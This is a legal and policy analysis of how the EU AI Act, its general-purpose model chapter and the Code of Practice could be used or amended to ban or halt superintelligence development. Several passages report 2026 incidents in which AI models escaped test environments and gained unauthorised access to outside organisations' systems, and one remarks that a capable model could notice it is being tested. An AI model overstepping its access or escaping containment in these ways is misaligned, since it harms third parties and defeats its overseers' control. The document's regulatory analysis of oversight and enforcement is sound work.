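Reproductive cloning is easier to ban than superintelligence development, partly because it requires a distinct step, implanting an embryo in a womb. The law can forbid that step without restricting research cloning, which begins in much the same way. Training a superintelligent model, however, might look exactly like training an ordinary one until the results were known. There was also never much money in cloning babies, whereas several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence.

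The EU's cosmetics rules are a closer model for a drafter because they directly prohibit a laboratory activity and rest on the internal-market power. Companies have not been allowed to test finished cosmetics on animals in the EU since 2004, or ingredients since 2009. Since 2013, they have also been unable to sell cosmetics in the EU if the products or their ingredients were tested on animals to meet the requirements of EU cosmetics law. Testing harms animals whether or not the product is ever sold, and an uncontrollable AI might likewise become dangerous while it is still in the laboratory.

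The Court might not uphold such a ban on laboratory work if someone challenged it properly. France tried to overturn the directive that introduced the main cosmetics bans, but in 2005 the Court dismissed the case on procedural grounds without ruling on whether the internal-market power was a sufficient legal basis for the bans.

In C-592/14, decided in 2016, the Court explained how the ban on testing relates to the ban on selling. Some members of a federation of ingredient manufacturers had tested ingredients on animals outside the EU so that they could sell cosmetics in countries such as China and Japan. The federation, which brought the case, asked whether they could sell products with the same ingredients in the EU. The Court ruled that the EU could keep a product off its market if the company relied on data from those tests to show that the product was safe. Otherwise, companies could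 have evaded the testing ban by moving the tests abroad.

A drafter could adapt this pairing by forbidding certain development work in the EU, such as letting AI systems improve themselves without human direction, and forbidding the sale of any system that resulted from such work. How well this would work against laboratories abroad would depend on enforcement. The cosmetics rule relies on a safety report in which a company has to disclose the evidence it used. The AI version would need an equally reliable record of how a company had developed its model.

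The comparison fails when a company has no interest in selling. A cosmetics manufacturer tests ingredients because it wants customers, so a threat to its European sales is persuasive. A company with a superintelligent system might earn far more by using it internally, to trade shares or design new products, than it would lose by giving up its European subscribers. The ban on sales would therefore usefully supplement the ban on development but could not replace it.

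### The amendments a development ban would need

Adding the word "development" to Article 5 would not be enough, because other parts of the Act would cancel it. The drafter would have to change at least the following:

- Article 5(1) would need an entry that forbids developing the banned systems as well as supplying and using them. It should cover models too, since a company can finish a dangerous model before building any system around it. It should also prohibit attempts, in words like those of the cloning protocol.
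- Article 3 would need a definition of development that stated when it begins. The start of a training run is the obvious choice, but the definition should include later training and the addition of tools, either of which can make a finished model much more capable.
- The definition of a general-purpose AI model, also in Article 3, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. If the new entry used this term, it would miss exactly the models it was aimed at, unless the drafter removed that exclusion for the purposes of the ban.
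- Article 2(1) lists the people and companies to whom the Act applies. It includes providers, but a company becomes a provider only by supplying AI or putting it into service. The list would need to include anyone who develops a banned system or model in the EU.
- Article 2(6) and Article 2(8) would each need a sentence stating that the exclusion does not apply to the new entry.

The last change has a precedent in the Act. Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they fall under Article 5. The drafter could limit both research exclusions in the same way, so that only laboratories working close to the forbidden level of capability would lose them. Universities could still train models without consulting the Act, and safety researchers could still build small, deliberately flawed models to study.

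Opponents would object that much of the research on controlling advanced AI takes place in such laboratories. The drafter could answer this by allowing specified experiments with prior approval from an independent body, as Article 5 already does for live facial recognition by the police. That body would need enough expertise to refuse a bad application, even when the company applying knew far more about the system.

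Article 2(3) would be the hardest to amend. The drafter could state that the ban still applies to a private company working for a defence ministry, and the case law might support this. To stop governments from building superintelligence for their own armed forces, the member states would have to bind themselves by treaty.

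## What the Act's rules for the most capable models can already stop

A drafter who finds Article 5 hard to adapt might look to the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models. Unlike Article 5, that chapter regulates the models themselves, and it singles out the most capable ones. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to take a dangerous model off the EU market, but it is much less clear that the Commission can stop a company from building one.

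### Duties that give the regulator something to act on

The chapter's strictest duties apply to providers of models with systemic risk, broadly those trained with more than 10^25 operations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires them to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also protect the model and its hardware against attack and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

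None of these duties requires a company to stop. They matter here because they supply evidence that a model is dangerous, and because a company that neglects them breaks the law, which gives the Commission grounds to intervene. Security also matters because withdrawing a model achieves little if someone has already stolen a copy.

The duty to mitigate is the broadest of the four. It covers risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, and systemic risk includes harm to public safety or to society as a whole. A regulator can therefore enforce the duty without an identifiable victim, which it would need under most of Article 5. The European Commission says providers must also notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the AI Office should hear of such a model before the public does.

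### The Commission's powers, step by step

The European Commission prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers only when talks are not enough. The current text of those powers is on its help site, the AI Act Service Desk.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's safety documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. It must set a deadline and state the fines for false or incomplete answers.

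If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it can bring in independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that July, lets evaluators ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that host it and all the access the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off the logs that would record what the evaluators did. That should stop the company from learning the test questions, though it would not stop a clever model from noticing it was being tested. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the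 powers took effect.

Article 93 then allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure from a provider:

- steps to comply with the basic duties on all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation;
- mitigation of a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

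Oddly, the most drastic measures have the fewest conditions. The Commission must show only that they are "necessary and appropriate". A company would surely argue that this requires the Commission to try milder measures first, and the Commission seems to agree. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September that it could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A provider can also offer its own measures to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

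The July regulation contains the most useful power for dealing with superintelligence. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market, so the Commission can block a release before any damage occurs. To do so, it needs a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the provider has infringed the Act. A company with a dangerous model would find it difficult to argue that it had followed every rule, because one of the rules is to mitigate the danger.

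### Fines and the first uses of the powers

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €30 billion in turnover could pay up to €900 million. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. It gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings in writing, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

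The penalty for ignoring a measure under Article 93, including a recall, is also a fine. This may not restrain a company that thinks it is close to superintelligence. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), an opinion piece critical of the AI industry, Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. A fine of 3% of the previous year's turnover is small compared with a market of that size.

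So far the Commission has mostly used these powers to ask questions. The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and the number of recipients as more than 30.

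In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had done much the same during a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The AI Office had judged the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Reports up to early December describe requests for information, but no fine, withdrawal or recall.

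### Models that are still in the laboratory

The incidents happened while companies were testing their models, the stage at which the Commission's powers are most doubtful. The Commission told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing, because the Act is product legislation.

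The Act's text gives each side some support. Article 55 mentions risks from development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The two provisions could be reconciled if a company that intends to release a model must manage its risks from the start of training, while a model that will never reach the market stays outside the chapter. The chapter would then not cover a laboratory that kept a superintelligence to itself, unless its internal use counted as placing the model on the market.

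The AI Office also depends on companies to report incidents. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident. But according to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required a report on the Hugging Face incident but might not require one for similar incidents in future.

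Even if the duties apply during training, two of the three kinds of measure in Article 93 would be of little use. A company can't recall a model it hasn't released, and keeping its paperwork in order won't make the model safer. The third kind is mitigation. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify which mitigation measures they could require, and suggested cutting a model's internet access until its developer had fixed the problem. The Commission might argue that halting a training run is also mitigation. A court might disagree, since the Act explicitly provides a power to withdraw a model but not to stop its development.

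The superintelligent research assistant from the earlier example would face a different set of powers at each stage.

| Stage | What the Commission could try | What might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains the model | Demand information, evaluate the unfinished model and require safeguards | The definition that leaves out models in development |
| Staff use it internally | The same measures | A dispute over whether internal use counts as placing it on the market |
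| The company prepares to release it | Block the release with an interim measure | No prima facie evidence of an infringement |
| Customers use it on the company's servers | Restrict, withdraw or recall it | A company that would rather pay the fine |
| The company has published the weights | Order a recall | Copies that nobody can retrieve |

### The Code of Practice's rule on proceeding

The Act requires companies to mitigate systemic risks without specifying how much risk is too much. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts wrote, goes further. Signing it is voluntary, but most relevant providers have signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Following the code does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act, and companies that don't follow it must show that they comply by other adequate means.

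Under the code's chapter on safety and security, signatories must always manage four risks, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. These are loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signatories must manage loss of control even if they find the idea far-fetched. Six years earlier, the Commission's own ethics experts had reduced their warning about loss of control to a footnote.

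For each risk, signatories write scenarios of how things could go wrong, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. According to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they commit to using that judgement to decide whether to proceed with the model's development, release or use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises this as a series of go/no-go decisions. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again. It can repeat this cycle as often as it likes and does not have to abandon the project.

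The companies set the acceptance criteria themselves. Each signatory writes a framework that defines levels of risk, justifies its choice of criteria and outlines the safeguards it would need at each level. The framework must also describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed. A company could apparently meet this requirement by stating that outsiders have no influence.

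The AI Office has some influence over these choices. It receives the full framework within five business days of its confirmation, and the framework must be state of the art. The code also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. But it sets no maximum probability of disaster. Suppose two companies each estimate a one in a thousand chance that their next model will escape human control. The company that set its limit at one in ten thousand must hold back, while the one that set its limit at one in a hundred may go ahead. To stop the second company, the AI Office would have to show that the company's justification for its limit was inadequate, even though nobody has a reliable way to calculate the odds.

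On paper, the commitment covers development, since the decision that follows the assessment includes whether to continue it, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). But the code requires a full assessment only before a model goes on the market and in certain later circumstances. During training, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a given amount of compute. Worrying results should lead to a fuller assessment, but a company that chose its trigger points badly could finish training a dangerous model before doing that assessment.

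### The case for conditional control

Some of the Act's defenders think the EU should use these rules properly before it bans anything. The Commission said in September that it already had everything in place to enforce safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office can evaluate dangerous models and restrict or recall those on the EU market. He said the office needs more money, expertise and political support. He would rather deter irresponsible companies with clearer rules and heavy fines than ban research.

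A good argument for building on this chapter instead of Article 5 is that its rules are conditional. They can stop a model whose developer can't make it safe and allow one whose developer can. They also don't need a legal definition of superintelligence, because regulators only have to judge whether a particular model poses an unacceptable risk. An uncontrollable system would be a problem under these rules even if it were worse than humans at half of all cognitive tasks, while a highly capable but controllable one would not.

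The chapter's regulator can also inspect weights and run experiments, whereas the authorities that enforce Article 5 have mostly dealt with cameras, scores and workplace software. A ban would need expertise in examining models, since someone would have to find out which systems it covered.

The Commission can move the chapter's compute threshold by delegated act as technology changes, and it can designate additional models based on their capabilities, number of users, scalability or access to tools. This would help cover efficient future systems that a fixed compute limit would miss. However, delegated acts can only change which models face the duties. To give the Commission a new power to halt training, the Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act, as they would to add a prohibition to Article 5.

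### Amodei's proposal to block risky training

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law that would include the missing power. The law would rest on five principles: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government control over the pace of the most advanced development. Governments could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

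The EU already has versions of Amodei's first three principles. The AI Act requires risk assessments, the AI Office can order evaluations, and evaluators can get the same access as employees. But Amodei wants evaluators permanently inside the companies, and the EU's would come for a particular investigation. His other two principles have no real equivalent in the Act. They would apply to what a company does in its own laboratory, including internal use, which the Act does not clearly cover.

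Amodei doesn't want a ban. He considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he thinks it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also announced voluntary steps by Anthropic, and Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed a training run.

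Amodei's proposal goes part of the way towards what the campaigners want. A government that could block risky training could block every attempt at superintelligence, if it judged them all too risky. But under his system a company may train unless the government finds a reason to stop it, while under the Statement on Superintelligence nobody may develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that doing so is safe. When the evidence is unclear, as it probably would be, Amodei's system would allow a training run that the Statement would forbid.

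### Why ban advocates want more

Under the Code of Practice, a company decides whether the chance of losing control of its model is acceptable. People who want to ban superintelligence reject this approach because they think no company has the right to make that decision for everyone else, however careful its assessment.

The code could work as a ban for now, much like a conditional entry modelled on the nudification ban, because anyone who honestly assesses a system that nobody can control should find the risk unacceptable. But the people making the assessment believe they can succeed and stand to profit if they do. Amodei writes that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Someone who sincerely holds it could follow the code's procedure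 for assessing a superintelligent model and decide to go ahead.

The other objection is that enforcement under the chapter comes too late. Last summer's models got into other organisations' computers before the companies had released them, and the Commission sent its formal questions only afterwards. Those models did limited damage, but a superintelligence that escaped during testing might leave no one able to request information, and a recall would work only if its makers could still switch it off.

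The chapter also deals with models one at a time. Pandit points out that a provider can respond to an incident by shutting down the model and using a different one, even though the important question is how to prevent the next incident. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, has said the Commission's information requests are a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

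These objections seem right about the chapter as it stands, but weaker against what it could become. The EU could let the AI Office set the limit for loss of control, require a full assessment before large training runs, and give the Commission power to suspend those runs. If the limit were strict enough, these changes would amount to a conditional ban, enforced by people who can inspect the models. A campaigner might still prefer an entry in Article 5, because legislators would have to repeal a prohibition in public, while a regulator can quietly relax a risk limit.

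## The Commission's test for a new prohibition

Anyone trying to persuade the EU to add superintelligence to the Article 5 list would naturally start with Article 112(1) of the Act, which requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether the list needs changing and to send its findings to the Parliament and the Council. The first findings are in the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), dated 20 May. Bertuzzi's *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (2026) gives the deadline as August 2025, which makes the report about nine months late.

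In its review, the Commission had to decide what would justify a new prohibition. Its answer is the closest thing the EU has to a test for adding one, though the review does not mention superintelligence.

### Two conditions the Commission had to infer

The Act contains criteria for extending its list of high-risk uses: a new use must pose at least as much risk as those already listed. It has no equivalent for Article 5. The European Commission therefore inferred two conditions from the purpose of the existing bans, and both must hold:

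- new or emerging AI practices undermine EU values or the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the present list does not cover them;
- gaps remain despite other EU legislation, so that the prohibitions themselves need another look.

The Commission says there are "at least" two conditions, and it seems to have another in mind. Elsewhere in the review it expects "substantial evidence" of a practice that is "especially harmful and abusive", a phrase adapted from recital 28. "Abusive" suggests that somebody is mistreating somebody else. That fits social scoring much better than superintelligence, because a laboratory that loses control of its own system is reckless but has not obviously abused anyone.

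The conditions also leave out safety, although under Article 112(10) the Commission must consider the effect of AI on "health and safety, and on fundamental rights" when it proposes amendments (European Commission, *Article 112*). The case against superintelligence is mostly about safety, so campaigners could fairly ask the Commission, which wrote the conditions and can change them, to add safety to the test.

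The conditions also do not bind the Parliament or the Council. Their negotiators agreed on the nudification ban on 7 May, thirteen days before the Commission formally reported the gap that the ban was meant to close. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the new prohibitions were "very rushed" and that the Commission made poor use of the Advisory Forum, the body through which companies and civil society advise it on the Act. The test matters most to people who want the Commission's support or need to explain to legislators why a new ban is necessary.

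### What the Commission looked at

The European Commission drew on three kinds of evidence: the views of member states, a public consultation and a database of AI incidents.

At a meeting in May 2025, most of the member states present saw no need to change the list, and nine confirmed this in writing. Their main reason was that they had little experience to judge the prohibitions by, since these had applied for only three months and nobody was enforcing them yet. That is a reason to wait before judging the existing bans, but it is weak evidence of whether governments would support a ban on something quite different.

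The consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses. Slightly more than 10% of them, or about 60, proposed additional prohibitions. That share is not a reliable measure of public demand for new bans. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the existing list. The consultation was mainly about high-risk systems, and 150 of the responses came from companies, compared with 56 from civil society organisations.

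For incidents, the Commission used a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development, which uses AI to collect reports of harm and near harm, mostly from the news. It listed 3,791 incidents between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or were matters for other EU laws, such as copyright disputes. Another tenth or so involved products like medical devices and self-driving cars, which have their own rules. The Commission examined around 30% more closely, and about two thirds of those had some connection with Article 5. That works out as:

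3,791 × 0.30 × 2/3 ≈ 760 incidents

The Commission admits that the database is incomplete and unverified, covers the whole world and often gives too little detail to classify an event. The bigger problem for superintelligence is that the Commission excluded "hypothetical" incidents, meaning those that presented a risk but had caused no harm when reported. It limited further analysis to damage that had happened or had been reasonably likely to happen. Applied strictly, that filter would remove every argument for banning superintelligence except those based on weaker systems.

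The Commission also had no category for incidents under the rules on general-purpose models, though it had categories for Article 5 and for the high-risk and transparency rules. The omission is understandable, because the rules on general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, after the period it studied. But it means the Commission did not examine whether the most capable models cause problems that the Act fails to address.

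### Why deepfakes passed and malware did not

Two proposals show how the Commission applies its conditions in practice.

One member state suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could damage critical infrastructure, compromise databases or endanger fundamental rights. The European Commission concluded that existing EU legislation seemed to cover these risks sufficiently, citing the EU's cybersecurity laws and a 2013 directive that requires member states to criminalise attacks on computer systems, but it marked the subject for further monitoring.

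The case for banning sexual deepfakes was stronger. The Commission found a considerable number of incidents involving systems "intended or capable of" making nude or sexually explicit images of real people, including children. It then checked whether the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability applied. They did not, because such a system does not manipulate its victims into doing anything harmful. The Commission reported a potential regulatory gap, which entries (ba) and (bb) have since closed.

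The Commission does not seem to have applied a consistent standard. It dismissed the malware proposal by pointing to legislation outside the Act, but when it explained why deepfakes were not yet covered, it compared them only with Article 5's existing prohibitions. Other laws, including national criminal law and the EU's rules for online platforms, already dealt with parts of the deepfake problem. The Commission does say that other laws may approach a problem from a different angle and leave part of it unsolved, but that is equally true of malware. The criminal law on hacking punishes people who attack computers or supply tools for attacking them, and it generally requires intent, so it does little about a company whose AI agent breaks into a network without anyone intending it to.

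The most likely explanation is the difference in evidence. The deepfake ban was backed by hundreds of news stories, several consultation responses and, by the time the review came out, a scandal and a political agreement, while the malware ban was backed by one government. The Commission appears more willing to find a legal gap when it can already see that the gap is harming people.

### Whether building superintelligence is a "practice"

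The rights condition applies to a "new or emerging AI practice". The Act does not define "practice", but every prohibition in Article 5 concerns supplying or using a system.

Supplying a superintelligent system would probably qualify as a "practice". The deepfake finding covered systems merely "capable of" producing the images, so a practice can consist of supplying something with a dangerous ability. It is less clear that building such a system and keeping it in the laboratory would qualify. An opponent would say that the Act regulates a market, so "practice" should not cover development that happens before a system reaches that market.

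That objection is weaker than it sounds, because the review is about what the law should become, and a new prohibition always covers something the law did not cover before. Training AI models is also a practice in the ordinary sense of the word. The objection does have a procedural point, because Article 112(1) covers only the list itself, while a ban on development would also require changes to the Act's scope and definitions. Supporters of a ban should therefore also cite Article 112(10), which allows the Commission to propose amendments to any part of the Act.

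The Commission could object that superintelligence is not a "new or emerging" practice, because nobody has built one and a practice has to exist before anyone can review it. A submission can meet this objection by describing what laboratories are doing now. Several are trying to build AI that far exceeds human abilities, and are using their present models to do a growing share of the research. EU bodies are already following this work. The AI Board's members took stock of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research at their November 2026 meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). A submission about superintelligence in general might not qualify, but one about AI systems that design their successors without meaningful human direction would concern an emerging practice by any reasonable standard.

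### The rights at stake

Campaigners have mostly argued on grounds of survival and security. Pinsent Masons reported that when Alex Sobel introduced the UK bill, he told MPs that superintelligent AI was a threat to national security which a sovereign country could not allow. That argument fits the Commission's test poorly, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. To meet the test, campaigners have to restate the same fears as threats to rights or to EU values.

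| Feared result | Right or value | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, up to human extinction | Right to life (Charter, Article 2) | Showing that the risk is real enough to act on |
| AI, or whoever commands it, displaces elected governments | Democracy and the rule of law, both EU values | Explaining how a private laboratory's work leads to this |
| People live under the control of AI systems | Dignity and liberty (Charter, Articles 1 and 6) | The same, with even less evidence |
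| Human labour loses its value | Right to engage in work (Charter, Article 15) | The Charter protects access to work, not the demand for it |

The right to life is the obvious one to rely on. It would be a new kind of ground for Article 5, but the Commission's condition doesn't rule it out.

Building a system in a laboratory does not in itself kill anyone, so it may not fit the Commission's description of the existing prohibitions as covering practices that violate rights "by their inherent nature". The Commission's test for a new prohibition uses the verb "undermine", which is easier to satisfy because an activity can undermine people's safety by exposing them to danger.

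European human rights law supports that reading. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, the European Court of Human Rights considered a 1993 methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, which killed 39 people in the slum beside it. Experts had warned the authorities of the danger in a report two years earlier. The court held in 2004 that the right to life obliges states to regulate dangerous activities, and that Turkey had violated that right by failing to act on a risk it knew about. The right to life in the EU Charter has the same meaning as the one this court interprets, so an activity can engage it before anybody dies.

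Turkey's failure, however, concerned a "real and immediate" risk from a specific rubbish tip to people who lived a few metres away. A government could accept the principle and still deny that superintelligence meets the standard. It would also have to weigh competing rights, including the freedom of scientific research and the freedom to run a business. Neither is absolute, but a ban that restricts them has to be proportionate, which is harder to show when the danger is vague.

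### Whether the model rules already fill the gap

The condition about gaps may be the harder one to meet, because the Commission can say that the Act already has a chapter on the most capable models, which covers the risk of losing control of them. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted by Cornelißen, said in September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". The Commission would find it awkward to report a gap after telling the public that it can handle dangerous models.

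Some of the people most worried about AI have also put enforcement first. In November a group of organisations wrote to EU leaders about what they called a seismic shift in systemic risk. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their demands, which include full enforcement of the model rules, up to fines and removal from the market, and the capacity to verify what companies claim about their models. The demands do not include a new prohibition, although Stuart Russell, who signed the letter, also signed the Statement on Superintelligence. The two positions are compatible, but an opponent of a ban could cite the letter as evidence that the existing rules should be given a proper try.

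The condition refers to "other applicable EU legislation", but in the first review the Commission also counted the Act's own rules. It rejected some suggestions because the high-risk or transparency rules covered them, and it would surely treat the model rules, which are part of the same Act, the same way.

Supporters of a ban have a better reply: the model rules give the Commission no clear power to regulate a model that stays in the laboratory or to halt a training run. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission may open formal investigations into the two companies in December or January over models that broke out of tests. Bloomberg's sources thought that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment even though they occurred during internal research. In October, legal experts had doubted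 that the Act covers incidents during internal research.

Either outcome would help to settle whether there is a gap. If the Commission dropped the cases because the research exclusion protected the companies, it would have documented the gap itself. If it fined them and the Court of Justice agreed, the rules would evidently apply to testing. The remaining gap would then be narrower, because the EU could punish a laboratory for managing its risks badly but might still be unable to forbid the project. Campaigners therefore have an interest in seeing the Commission lose. The Commission has an interest in reading its powers broadly, so it will be reluctant to concede a gap while the cases are open.

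Even a proven gap would not necessarily lead to a new prohibition in Article 5. The gap has to be one that calls for a review of the prohibitions, and the Commission could answer that the right fix is to amend the chapter on general-purpose AI models to include a power to suspend training. Supporters of a ban would then have to show why conditions that rest on a company's own risk assessment are not enough.

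### Whether a harm that has not happened can count

The most basic objection to a superintelligence ban is that it rests on a forecast. Every prohibition in the Act concerns something that people had already done, with AI or older technology, before the EU banned it. If the Commission again excludes hypothetical incidents, it could reject a submission on superintelligence without considering its merits.

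Supporters can point out that some of the existing prohibitions already let a regulator act before anyone is harmed. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability apply when significant harm is "reasonably likely", and the nudification ban's rule on missing safeguards applies when the forbidden output is reasonably foreseeable.

The phrase "reasonably likely" is of limited help here. It lets a regulator act against a system before that system causes harm, once legislators have decided from experience that systems of its kind are harmful. It does not show that legislators may add a whole category without such experience. The phrase also sets a high bar for a ban based on catastrophic risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% has an excellent reason to want a ban, but would not normally call the catastrophe likely.

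The Act's definition of risk is more useful, because it combines the probability of harm with its severity. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, so a 1% chance of an event that killed them all would amount to 4.5 million expected deaths. Article 112(11) requires the AI Office to develop a method for evaluating "risk levels", and a method that ignored every harm yet to occur would measure only past harm. Excluding hypothetical incidents makes sense for sorting thousands of news reports, but it would be hard to defend as a general rule about what the EU may prohibit.

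Multiplying a huge harm by an invented probability can produce a large expected harm. To separate serious warnings from invented ones, EU law uses the precautionary principle, which allows the EU to act against a risk before science has established whether the risk is real or how large it is. The treaties state the principle for environmental policy, and the EU's courts also apply it to health and safety.

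The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health* (T-13/99), which the EU's General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, decided in 2002. Farmers were adding the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster. The Council withdrew its authorisation in 1998, fearing that bacteria would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect humans. Scientists had not proved that this was happening, and the EU's committee of experts did not think the antibiotic posed an immediate risk. Pfizer, which made it, sued and lost. The court held that the EU need not wait for full proof of a danger before acting, and that it may depart from its experts' opinion if it gives good scientific reasons.

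Under the same judgment, the EU may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk or on mere conjecture. The available scientific data must adequately support the claim that a danger exists, even if they are inconclusive. The EU also may not demand proof of zero risk, because nobody can prove that anything is free of risk.

A superintelligence ban would have to fall on the right side of that line, and the evidence has improved. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and got into other organisations' computers. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* calls these "loss-of-control incidents". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has warned that such incidents are likely to recur, according to Uuk. The first review could not have included such incidents because its count ended in May 2025.

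The incidents are good evidence that developers sometimes fail to contain their current models, but weaker evidence about superintelligence. The models did limited damage and their makers regained control, so a sceptic could say the episodes show a fixable problem with test environments. In *Pfizer* the EU at least understood the mechanism, since biologists had long known that bacteria exchange resistance genes. With superintelligence, researchers disagree about both the mechanism and the probability. Still, a danger that leading scientists take seriously, that some developers acknowledge, and that has appeared in a milder form is more than conjecture. Under the *Pfizer* standard, the fact that the harm is still in the future does not seem to bar the EU from acting.

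The precautionary principle permits precautionary measures but seldom requires them. In a policy paper from 2000, the Commission committed itself to measures that are proportionate, that take account of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and that it reviews as science progresses. Opponents of a ban would argue that it could forgo medicines and discoveries that superintelligence might produce. Supporters could reply that a ban lasting until scientists agree that development is safe is the kind of provisional measure the Commission had in mind. The Commission also accepted in the paper that the law may require producers to show that a product is safe before selling it, as it does with medicines.

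### The next review and what a submission would need

The European Commission says its next assessment is due in 2026. If the first was due in August 2025, the second was presumably due a year later, but there was no sign of it in early December. The reviews will continue for as long as the Commission has the power to adopt delegated acts under the Act. The Act grants that power for five years from 1 August 2024, then renews it automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council of the European Union objects.

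Article 112(9) requires the Commission to take into account the positions of the AI Board, the Parliament, the Council and "other relevant bodies or sources". A campaign group could therefore submit evidence, although a parliamentary resolution would be harder to ignore. Campaigners could also try to influence the Commission through the Act's advisory bodies. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, contributed questions to the Commission's inquiries about the incidents and is planning work on loss of control. The Advisory Forum discussed AI agents in November as a possible subject for its advice, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

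To have a chance under the present test, a submission would have to contain:

- a description of the practice as something companies are doing now, such as having AI systems develop more capable successors that nobody knows how to control;
- the rights and values it undermines, with a plausible chain of events from the laboratory to the harm;
- incidents described in enough detail to classify, including what the model did, what damage followed and whether it affected anyone in the EU;
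- scientific evidence about more capable systems, such as test results and expert forecasts, with the disagreements left in;
- an account of which EU laws apply at each stage of development, and why a stronger power over training would not be enough;
- draft wording for the entry, together with the changes it would need elsewhere in the Act.

The fifth item would take the most work, and petitions leave it out. The Statement on Superintelligence did not need to discuss the EU's cybersecurity directives, but the Commission rejected the malware proposal because of them.

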